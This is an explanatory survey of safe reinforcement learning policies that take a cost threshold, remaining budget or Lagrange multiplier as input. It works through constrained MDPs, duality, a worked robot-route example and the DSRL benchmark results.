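# Safe reinforcement learning policies that take a cost threshold or safety budget as input

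## Cost thresholds and the case for one adjustable policy

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favor behavior that earns more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures what the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, speeding, or energy use. Usually the designer sets a limit on cost and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Changing the limit requires training again. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to avoid this by making the limit an input, so that one trained agent behaves cautiously when the user allows little cost and more boldly when the user allows more.

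### Rewards, costs and constraints

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s,a). A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of that run, and the return is the total reward along it. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

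A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has, in addition, a cost signal c(s,a), zero or positive, and a cost threshold d. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of a policy and J_c(π) its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximize J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

In many tasks the cost is simply 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so J_c counts unsafe steps.

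In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the standard argument for using a constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every collision. Designers can't work out beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety. A penalty that is too small yields an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may yield an agent that learns nothing. A threshold d lets the designer specify the acceptable cost directly. Ray and colleagues also consider the objection that constraints only move the difficulty, since an agent that respects d will still be unsafe if the cost function is badly designed. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do rewards, and that a cost for striking a person transfers between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. Even so, adjusting d is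 only useful if the cost measures the right thing.

The constraint above limits only the expected cost. With a threshold of 25, a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode satisfies it, and so does one that incurs no cost in nineteen episodes and 500 in the twentieth. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that the expected total treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter per-episode constraint, which requires the total cost of an episode to stay at or below d with probability one, so low-cost episodes cannot offset one that exceeds d.

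Ray and colleagues list intermediate forms such as chance constraints, which cap the probability of a large total cost, and constraints on the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. A constraint on the plain average also limits how often large totals occur. By Markov's inequality, if the expected cost is at most 25, then at most one episode in ten can cost 250 or more. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a suitable choice of cost function makes an expected-cost constraint imply a constraint on the probability of staying inside a safe set, but the two are not equivalent.

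State-wise safety is at the strict end of the range. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines it by feasibility, where a state is feasible if some policy starting there meets the constraint at every future step. When any cost counts as a violation, this amounts to a per-episode threshold of zero, so the user has no threshold to adjust.

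### What a threshold of 25 means

"Total cost" has two meanings in this literature, and the two totals differ by a factor of ten or more on ordinary tasks. The undiscounted total is the sum of the costs in an episode. The discounted total first multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less.

A cost threshold of 25 is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it limits the discounted or undiscounted total. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 1,000, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted total is (1 − 0.99^1000)/(1 − 0.99), or about 100. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the largest meaningful discounted threshold as c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100, which no agent can exceed however long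 the episode. Over 1,000 steps, a threshold of 25 allows unsafe behavior on 2.5% of the steps if it limits the undiscounted total, and on about 25% if it limits the discounted total.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a discounted threshold of about p/(1 − γ) for a long episode in which a fraction p of the steps are unsafe and spread evenly. For p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 that is 10, while the undiscounted count over 1,000 steps is 100. The assumption of even spread matters a lot, because late unsafe steps add almost nothing to a discounted cost measured from the start of the episode. Twenty-five unsafe steps at the very start have a discounted total of about 22, while twenty-five at the very end total about 0.001.

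Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, note that many tasks state the threshold as an undiscounted episode sum even though the theory uses discounted returns, and that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost it bounds. Papers on adjustable policies regularly mix the two scales. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the constraint with a discounted sum but measure violations with an undiscounted one. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also define a discounted cost return, but compute the budget for each recorded trajectory by adding its raw costs. Unless an implementation rescales one of the two, comparing a discounted prediction with an undiscounted budget makes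 the constraint much looser than it appears. For example, a predicted discounted cost of 10 satisfies a budget of 25 even if the undiscounted episode total will be about 100.

The choice between discounted and undiscounted cost can also change which methods appear to work. *SaFormer* (2023), which uses sequence modeling to learn from recorded data, compares methods on a simulated running robot with a threshold of 400 for discounted cost and 4,300 for undiscounted cost. Every baseline exceeds the undiscounted threshold.

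### Training for a single threshold

Most methods in this area are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, normally a neural network that takes the state and outputs an action or a distribution over actions. The designer also trains two critics. The reward critic Q_r(s,a) predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there, and the cost critic Q_c(s,a) does the same for cost. Training the cost critic shrinks the squared difference between Q_c(s,a) and a target, which is the cost just incurred plus γ times the critic's prediction at the next state and action. The reward critic learns the same way from reward. The actor then learns to choose actions with high Q_r, subject to a limit on Q_c.

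The commonest way to impose that limit is the Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a price:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price per unit of cost. At λ = 2, an action that brings 3 more reward and 1 more cost than its rival is worth taking, and an action that brings only 1 more reward for the same extra cost is not. Training alternates two steps. The actor improves J_r(π) − λ J_c(π) at the current price. Then the price moves according to how far the cost is from the threshold:

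λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose d = 25 and η = 0.01. If the current policy costs 40, λ rises by 0.15 and the next round of training makes the agent more careful. If the policy costs 10, λ falls by 0.15, though never below zero, and the agent has more room to pursue reward. When the process settles with a positive λ, the cost is at the threshold.

In this scheme, the threshold d is used only to update λ. The term λd is a constant in the actor's step, so it doesn't affect which action is better. The threshold therefore influences the policy only through λ, and once training stops, the network's weights encode behavior suited to one value of λ. Changing d afterwards has no effect because the trained policy doesn't take it as an input.

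The alternation is not always smooth, because the multiplier reacts to cost that the policy has already incurred and so tends to overshoot. *SaFormer* attributes the oscillation of one Lagrangian baseline to its changing multipliers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the plain update with a PID controller, which responds to the present excess, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. Even so, Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that Lagrangian methods did better on their benchmark than Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a fresh penalty coefficient at every update.

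These policies can be trained online or offline. In online training, the agent interacts with the environment, usually a simulator, and gathers new trajectories as its policy changes. It will try unsafe actions while it learns. Offline training uses only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Brahmanage and Kumar give the example of the Singapore Strait, where nobody can let a ship learn by trial and error, but vessels' tracking systems have recorded many real voyages. In offline training, the critics have to evaluate actions that may not appear in the records. If the cost critic underestimates the cost of such an action, the policy becomes unsafe without any warning during training.

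### One policy for a range of thresholds

Cost thresholds change with circumstances. Yao and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that should accept different amounts of risk on an empty highway and in a crowded city, even though its controls are the same. Guo and colleagues mention speed limits that vary along the road, and they allow the threshold to differ between runs or change during a run.

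Yao and colleagues state the problem formally. Give the policy a second argument, so that it becomes π(a|s,d), and ask that for every d in a range from d_min to d_max:

π(·|·,d) maximizes J_r(π(·|·,d)) subject to J_c(π(·|·,d)) ≤ d.

A single policy that takes the cost threshold d as input must solve a family of CMDPs, one for each value of d. Raising d never rules out a policy that was already allowed, so the best attainable reward stays the same or rises with d. The curve of best attainable reward against d is the reward-cost frontier. The problem is difficult because training should gather data at only a few thresholds, since otherwise it saves little over training separate policies, yet the policy should also respect the thresholds in between. Meeting a threshold not used in training, with no further training, is called zero-shot adaptation.

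The straightforward alternative is to train a separate policy for each threshold d. This needs no new theory, but the number of training runs grows with the number of thresholds. Yao and colleagues test thresholds from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, which would require thirteen runs for each combination of task and random seed. If training involves real-world interaction, each run would also involve its own unsafe exploration.

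An alternative that needs less training is to train a few policies and keep them all. If the policies were trained for thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 and the user asks for 35, the nearest safe choice is the policy for 20, which leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. Interpolation tries to recover the difference by mixing two neighboring policies, with more weight on the closer one. For a threshold of 25, it uses three quarters of the policy for 20 and one quarter of the policy for 40. The same formula can extrapolate to a threshold of 10, with weights of 1.5 on the policy for 20 and −0.5 on the policy for 40. Yao and colleagues found that this worked acceptably for robots with simple dynamics but poorly for drones and four-legged robots. There is no general reason why it should work. For example, if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average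 steers into the obstacle.

The remaining option is a threshold-conditioned policy, one network that receives the threshold, or something derived from it, along with the state. In principle, a flexible enough network can match the specialist for each d. Much of what it learns should also apply at every threshold, since a car has to recognize the same pedestrians whether its limit is 20 or 25. In practice, the network and the data are finite, and compromises made for one threshold can cause errors at another. A conditioned policy also needs testing across the whole range of thresholds, while a specialist needs testing at only one. Yao and colleagues' method, CCPO, trains a conditioned policy online.

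Researchers have used three quantities as the extra input:

- The threshold d itself, constant through the episode. The user's number goes straight in, but the policy has no record of how much cost the episode has already incurred.
- The remaining budget b, which starts at d and shrinks. Guo and colleagues subtract each cost as it occurs, so that b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t. On the discounted scale the simplest update, which Brahmanage and Kumar describe, is b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t)/γ, where dividing by γ restates what is left from the next step's point of view. With b = 25, a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the new budget is about 24.2.
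- The multiplier λ. The policy learns how to act at each price of cost, and a separate procedure finds the price that corresponds to the user's d.

Whether a policy should take a constant threshold d or the remaining budget as input depends partly on the type of constraint. For a discounted expected-cost constraint, standard CMDP theory guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a constant d is enough. Under a per-episode constraint, an agent that has used 24 of its 25 units has to act differently from an agent in the same state that has used none, and only the remaining budget distinguishes them. Budgets have been an explicit part of the decision process since work on budgeted Markov decision processes in 2016.

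### How researchers measure adjustability

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots and cars. In the Run tasks, the agent earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, so the highest-reward path lies partly outside the safe region. Reward and cost conflict by design in these tasks, and without that conflict every threshold would give the same policy.

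The common benchmark for offline work is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It has 38 tasks in three environment families and more than 75,000 trajectories. Keswani and colleagues were still testing on it in 2026.

| Family | What the agent does | Tasks | Trajectories | Test thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyGymnasium | Robots reach goals, press buttons, push boxes, circle, or run under a speed limit | 21 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 |
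| BulletSafetyGym | Balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots do the Run and Circle tasks, in shorter episodes | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | A car drives in simulated traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

Liu and colleagues produced the data by training several safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost threshold. They then merged the trajectories and removed some from regions where many had nearly the same reward and cost. The resulting datasets cover a wide range of costs, which suits adjustable policies well, perhaps better than records from a single careful operator would. The package also has a filter that deletes trajectories within a chosen cost range, so researchers can test policies at thresholds the data does not cover.

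The thresholds and episode costs in DSRL are undiscounted totals. To compare across thresholds, Liu and colleagues divide:

normalized cost = (C + ε)/(d + ε),

where C is the measured episode cost and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when d = 0. A value above 1 is a violation. They rescale reward as well, so that 0 and 100 stand for the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, and report the averages over three thresholds, three random seeds and twenty evaluation episodes.

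That averaging suits a comparison of algorithms but is a weak test of adjustability. Suppose a policy ignores its threshold and always incurs a cost of 15. At thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, its normalized costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The mean is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by 50% and never adjusts to the threshold. Yao and colleagues measure violation as max(0, C − d) at each threshold, so a cost below a generous limit cannot offset an excess at a strict one, and they report the average for untrained thresholds separately. Their measure still does not penalize a policy for being too conservative. Detecting that requires plotting both cost and reward against d at every threshold. If an adjustable policy works, its cost rises with the threshold without exceeding it, at least until extra cost no longer increases reward.

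## Lagrange multipliers as the policy's input

A policy that takes λ as an input can trade reward against cost at many different rates, but users think in terms of a cost threshold d. An operator who can accept 25 units of cost per episode usually doesn't know whether that corresponds to λ = 0.5 or λ = 5, so a λ-conditioned policy is useful only with a way to convert d into λ. The reward-cost frontier relates d to λ.

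### The shape of the frontier

Let P(d) be the reward on the frontier at threshold d. If policies may randomize, P is concave, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before.

Suppose policy A earns P(10) at a cost of 10 and policy B earns P(20) at a cost of 20. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, its expected cost is 15 and its expected reward is halfway between P(10) and P(20). P(15) is at least that high, so the curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points.

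An agent that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the result, which an ordinary policy π(a|s) can't do. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that an ordinary policy can do equally well. Their proof uses the occupation measure of a policy,

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. The expected total reward is the sum of r(s,a)ρ(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the same formula with c(s,a) gives the expected cost. Both are linear in ρ. The set of occupation measures is convex, so a half-and-half mix of A's and B's measures is itself the measure of some policy, whose reward and cost lie exactly halfway between theirs. That policy does not average the two policies' actions, which is the kind of interpolation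 that can steer a car into an obstacle. In each state it picks A's action or B's at random, with more weight on whichever policy visits the state more often.

A robot that chooses one of three options on each trip illustrates the frontier. Waiting has cost 0 and reward 0, a side street has cost 1 and reward 6, and a main road has cost 4 and reward 10. The threshold is an expected cost of 2.5 per trip. A robot that can't randomize does best by taking the side street every time, for a reward of 6, because the main road exceeds the threshold. A robot that takes the main road with probability w and the side street otherwise has an expected cost of 1 + 3w, which equals 2.5 at w = 1/2, for an expected reward of 8. Mixing the main road with waiting instead allows the main road on 62.5% of trips, for an expected reward of only 6.25.

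The whole frontier consists of three straight pieces:

- P(d) = 6d for d between 0 and 1, where the robot mixes waiting and the side street;
- P(d) = 6 + (4/3)(d − 1) for d between 1 and 4, where it mixes the two streets;
- P(d) = 10 for d above 4, where it always takes the main road and the threshold no longer matters.

### The multiplier as the slope

At a price λ, the agent maximizes J_r(π) − λ J_c(π). Let W(λ) be the highest value it can reach. Any policy that meets the threshold has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so subtracting λ(J_c(π) − d) from its reward can't lower the result. Therefore

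J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ≤ W(λ) + λd.

This holds for every policy within the threshold, so W(λ) + λd is an upper bound on P(d) for any λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and P(d). The table shows this calculation for the robot at three thresholds.

| λ | Best option | W(λ) | Bound at d = 0.5 | Bound at d = 2.5 | Bound at d = 5 |
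| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Main road | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Main road | 6 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 4/3 | Either street | 4.67 | 5.33 | 8 | 11.33 |
| 2 | Side street | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | Side street or waiting | 0 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 8 | Waiting | 0 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

The lowest bounds are 3, 8 and 10, at multipliers of 6, 4/3 and 0. They equal P(0.5), P(2.5) and P(5), so the duality gap is zero at all three thresholds. The first three columns don't depend on the threshold d, so the hard part, finding the best action for each multiplier, has to be done only once. Changing d only changes the multiple of λ that is added.

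The same inequality shows that the best multiplier is the slope of the frontier. If λ* gives a bound equal to P(d), then every policy satisfies

J_r(π) ≤ P(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d).

The right-hand side is a line with slope λ* that touches the frontier at d, and no policy lies above it. So λ* is the rate at which the best reward rises as the user permits more cost. At d = 2.5 the slope is 4/3, and raising the threshold to 3.5 increases the best reward from 8 to 9.33.

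The correspondence between d and λ is not one-to-one in either direction. Every threshold strictly between 1 and 4 has the same multiplier, 4/3, because the frontier is straight there. At d = 1, where the frontier bends, any λ from 4/3 to 6 is a valid multiplier.

### What a zero duality gap assumes

Constrained reinforcement learning is not a convex problem in π, so a zero gap is not guaranteed in advance. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for discounted problems if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the threshold (Slater's condition). The policy must also be allowed to randomize. If the robot has to pick a single option and stay with it, the best reward at d = 2.5 falls to 6 while the lowest bound is still 8, so the gap is 2.

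In practice, the policy is a neural network, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action distribution differs from the ideal one by at most ε in every state, the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if the network is very accurate.

The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the duality gap is nonzero. The gap is zero when the range is a single value. A designer who wants the constraint to hold for every plausible model of the environment therefore can't assume that some Lagrange multiplier solves the problem.

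Even with a zero duality gap, knowing λ* may not tell the agent what to do. At λ = 4/3, both streets score 4.67 after λ times the cost is subtracted from the reward, and so does every random mix of them. The robot therefore has no reason to choose the equal mix, which has a cost of 2.5, over always taking the main road, which has a cost of 4. No other fixed λ leads it to choose the equal mix either. At λ = 1.33 it always takes the main road and exceeds the threshold by 60%, and at λ = 1.34 it always takes the side street and gives up a quarter of the attainable reward.

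### Training at every price, choosing the price at run time

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) solves this by making λ part of the state and letting it change while the agent operates. Its constraints are minimum requirements on long-run averages. In terms of cost, the average cost per step over an infinite run must not exceed d.

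Training has three steps:

1. Sample a state s and a multiplier λ from a chosen range.
2. Compute the combined reward r(s,a) − λ(c(s,a) − d), with λ held constant.
3. Train a policy π(a|s,λ) on this reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If training succeeds, the network contains the best policy for every price in the range. At run time the network no longer changes, and the agent does the following:

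1. Start at λ = 0.
2. Act for T₀ steps with π(a|s,λ), and record the average cost c̄ over those steps.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(c̄ − d)), and return to step 2.

The update is the one that Lagrangian training uses, but here it selects among behaviors the network has already learned.

The threshold d appears in the training reward r − λ(c − d) but has no effect on the trained policy. For a fixed λ, the term λd doesn't depend on the agent's actions. It adds the same amount to every policy's average reward, so maximizing r − λ(c − d) gives the same policy as maximizing r − λc. The threshold matters only in the run-time update, where it determines whether λ rises or falls. A user can therefore change d from 2.5 to 1.5 between two steps without retraining the network.

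This argument holds only if λ stays constant while the agent trains. If the designer also ran the update during training, d would affect how λ changes, and the policy could learn to exploit that. λd must also add up to the same total for every policy. In tasks where episodes can end early, a bonus of λd per step rewards the agent for surviving longer, so the designer should train on r − λc instead.

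One policy serves only the thresholds whose multipliers lie within its training range. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' proof contains a bound that helps to choose this range. If some safe policy earns reward J_r† at a cost of J_c† < d, then every multiplier that nearly solves the dual problem satisfies

λ ≤ (P(d) − J_r† + ηB²/2) / (d − J_c†),

where B is the largest possible difference between a single cost and d. Using waiting as the safe policy and η = 0.1, the bound is about 3.3 at d = 2.5 and about 7.2 at d = 0.5. A robot that trained only on multipliers up to 4 would serve the first threshold and fail at the second, because waiting becomes worthwhile only at prices above 6. If d is below the minimum attainable cost, no safe policy exists and λ rises forever.

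### The example at run time

Suppose the robot updates λ after every trip, with η = 0.1 and d = 2.5. A trip on the main road costs 1.5 more than the threshold and raises λ by 0.15, while a trip on the side street costs 1.5 less and lowers λ by the same amount.

| Trip | λ before the trip | Choice | Cost | Average cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Main road | 4 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1.20 | Main road | 4 | 4.00 |
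| 10 | 1.35 | Side street | 1 | 3.70 |
| 11 | 1.20 | Main road | 4 | 3.73 |
| 12 | 1.35 | Side street | 1 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 1.35 | Side street | 1 | 2.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | Side street | 1 | 2.51 |

For the first nine trips, λ is too low and the robot takes the main road. After that, λ alternates between 1.35 and 1.20, on either side of 4/3, and the robot alternates between the two streets. Each pair of trips has an average cost of 2.5 and an average reward of 8. This alternation reproduces the best random mix of the two streets, which no single value of λ gives.

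In ordinary Lagrangian training, the same oscillation is a nuisance. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute it to the standard update acting as integral control, and damp it with a PID controller. Damping makes sense when training has to end with one network, because stopping at an arbitrary moment would otherwise leave the robot with a policy for the main road or a policy for the side street, and neither is right on its own. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't need λ to settle, because their agent keeps switching for as long as it operates.

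### Problems that no fixed multiplier solves

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a monitoring task to argue that this difficulty is general. An agent moves among three locations, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each location.

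Replacing the two requirements with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ means that the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0, which leaves too little for the other two. If λ₁ is above 1 and the larger of the two, the agent stays in R1 forever, and likewise for R2. If both are exactly 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including those that violate the requirements. No pair of multipliers makes the correct behavior the only optimal one.

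Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue more generally that a problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, while constrained problems often need randomization. When randomization is needed, several policies must tie at the best λ, as the two streets do at 4/3. They expect such problems to be widespread. How much this limits a fixed λ depends on the frontier. With three options, the frontier's straight pieces are long, and missing the threshold by one option means missing it by 1.5. A task with thousands of states can have a frontier made of many short pieces, or one close to a smooth curve, and a fixed λ may then come close enough to any threshold that the difference is negligible.

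The paper first tests the method on this three-location task, with 1,000 runs of 10 steps each and η = 0.5. Over the last 20 runs, the probability of staying in R1 jumps from 0 to 1 when λ₁ crosses 1. None of the individual policies meets the requirement, but the share of time in R1 over all the runs is one third. For comparison, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues run a standard primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy's weights and the multiplier together. There, λ₁ crosses 1 after about 382,000 runs. A λ-conditioned policy would switch at once, but this one doesn't switch until about 390,000 runs because it has to relearn what to do at the new value of λ₁. Meanwhile, λ₁ keeps growing and the violation gets larger.

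In their larger experiment, an agent moves in a 10 by 10 square with four regions, where it must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. They train with a basic policy gradient method for a million iterations, without any run-time updates. When they set the first region's multiplier to 5 and the others to 0, the agent heads for that region. They then run the update after every step with η = 0.01, in 100 independent runs of 200,000 steps. All 100 runs meet all four requirements, and the averages are well above them.

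This confirms that the update steers a trained network, but the test is easy. The requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, and there is no separate reward to maximize, so the experiment can't measure how much reward the method gives up. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested only one set of requirements, although the derivation implies that the same network would work for others.

### Long-run averages and single episodes

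The theorem behind the method assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin, that costs are bounded, that the agent acts optimally for each value of the multipliers, and that the average cost over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. A trained network meets the optimality assumption only approximately. A variant of the theorem replaces the unbiasedness assumption with a sufficiently long T₀ and a condition on the shape of the dual function. Under these conditions, the long-run average cost is at most d with probability one, and the expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. For the robot with η = 0.1, the reward bound is 0.31, compared with a reward of 8.

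The reason the cost averages out is visible in the update. Clipping at zero can only raise λ, so after K updates

Σ_k (c̄_k − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/η.

The left side is the accumulated excess of cost over d. If λ stays bounded, so does this excess, and its average per update goes to zero as the number of updates grows. If the average cost stayed above d forever, λ would grow without limit, but the existence of a strictly safe policy prevents this.

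The same formula also shows how far the method can exceed its allowance at the start. In the example, the robot is 13.5 over its allowance after nine trips. The excess then alternates between 12 and 13.5, so the average excess per trip shrinks only because the number of trips grows. A smaller step size tightens the reward guarantee but prolongs the early violation. At η = 0.01, the robot takes the main road 89 times before it first switches. Starting λ high makes the robot too cautious instead. From λ = 3 with η = 0.1, it takes the side street for twelve trips and its total cost never exceeds its allowance, but it collects less reward in the meantime.

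This matters most in episodic tasks. If the operator resets λ to 0 before each nine-trip episode, the robot takes the main road on every trip, and the average cost stays at 4. Carrying λ over between episodes restores the long-run average, but any single episode can still exceed the threshold.

In an appendix to *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that the Lagrangian construction is needlessly complicated, since an agent can simply track its accumulated cost. They also find it unclear whether the Lagrangian algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint almost surely, and they consider λ a poor indicator of risk within an episode. Their own method enforces a per-episode constraint by giving the policy its remaining budget.

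The two groups mean different things by "almost surely". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the average over an endless run is almost surely within the limit, which allows any finite stretch to exceed it. This guarantee doesn't help someone who needs every landing of an aircraft to be safe.

The complaint about λ as a signal is only partly right, because without clipping, λ equals its starting value plus η times the accumulated overspending. In the example, a λ of 1.35 means overspending of exactly 13.5. But clipping λ at 0 discards savings. If a robot waits for ten trips at λ = 0, it saves 25 units of cost, and λ stays at 0. The policy also learned to treat λ as a constant weight on cost, so it never plans for the allowance running out.

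### How reward and cost vary with λ in practice

The theory describes ideal policies, while *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) measures how trained ones behave. The researchers trained a separate policy at each of 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run. The study began with four navigation tasks, and a later version added four in which simulated robots run under a speed limit.

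Reward and cost generally both fall as λ rises, as the theory predicts. In a box-pushing task and a hopping-robot task, reward rises slightly with λ over a small range, which Spoor and colleagues suspect is an effect of smoothing noisy results. Results vary a lot between seeds, and the multiplier that corresponds to a cost of 25 differs between tasks.

To make multipliers comparable across tasks, they rescale the cost gradient by β, the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. The effective weight on cost is then λβ, and β changes throughout training, so λ is not the slope of the frontier. At λ = 1 the reward gradient and the rescaled cost gradient have equal size, but this doesn't show how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

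They also plot reward against cost, which gives an empirical frontier. In one task the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so tightening the threshold from 100 to 50 loses little reward, while tightening it from 20 to 10 loses a lot. In another task it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A true frontier can't have this second shape, because an agent could do better in the flat region by randomizing between policies on either side of it. Either training at some multipliers fell short of the best policy or the smoothing distorted the curve.

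The most useful result for translating λ into d comes from reversing the procedure. Spoor and colleagues found the λ at which each smoothed cost curve crosses the desired limit, trained new policies at that fixed λ, and compared them with policies whose λ two standard methods updated during training. For the four speed-limit tasks the costs were:

| Task | Limit 25, fixed λ | Limit 25, updated λ | Limit 400, fixed λ | Limit 400, updated λ |
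| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 6 ± 6 | 25 ± 6 and 27 ± 16 | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 and 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d | 3 ± 4 | 23 ± 6 and 30 ± 13 | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 and 418 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 ± 3 | 22 ± 15 and 17 ± 28 | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 and 387 ± 62 |
| Ant | 0.5 ± 1 | 28 ± 5 and 19 ± 8 | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 and 377 ± 132 |

At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier produced policies that were far too cautious. The four-legged Ant had a strongly negative average reward, while both versions that updated λ from observed cost earned over 3,300. At a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's average cost was closer to the limit, but the spread was enormous. An average over seeds can cross 25 smoothly as λ changes even if individual policies land well below or above it, so looking up λ in a table of averages is unreliable, at least for separately trained policies. Updating λ from observed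 cost did much better.

In the earlier version of the study, policies trained with an updated λ ended up better than any policy at the best fixed λ on two of the four navigation tasks, apparently because the changing λ led learning along a different path. This is another reason for caution about fixing λ. It is not known whether a network that trains at many values of λ at once shares this benefit.

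Conditioning takes less computation, though. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 training runs for one task's profile, at about 23 processor core-hours each. A λ-conditioned policy needs one training run per seed, after which producing a profile takes only test episodes. The user can also randomize between two multipliers whose expected costs fall on either side of the threshold. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average of all the policies visited during the run-time updates would solve the constrained problem, but that storing a long sequence of networks is impractical. With a λ-conditioned policy, the agent would only need to store the multipliers and draw one at random. For the robot, drawing 1.20 or 1.35 with equal probability before each trip gives an expected cost of 2.5 from the first trip on, which satisfies a constraint on expected cost but not a stricter one.

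Other methods compute a multiplier for each threshold during training, as CCPO does, and the user never handles λ at all.

### Adjusting λ without training on it

The run-time update can also steer a policy that never had λ as an input. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, work with a transformer that learns to imitate a teacher and adapts to a new task by reading the history of its own earlier episodes, while its weights stay fixed. They add a small component that predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. At run time, the probability of each action becomes proportional to

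π(a|s) exp(−λĉ(s,a)),

so a higher λ makes costly actions less likely. Their method, A-Lag, starts at λ = 0 and updates λ after each test episode according to how far the cost was from the budget.

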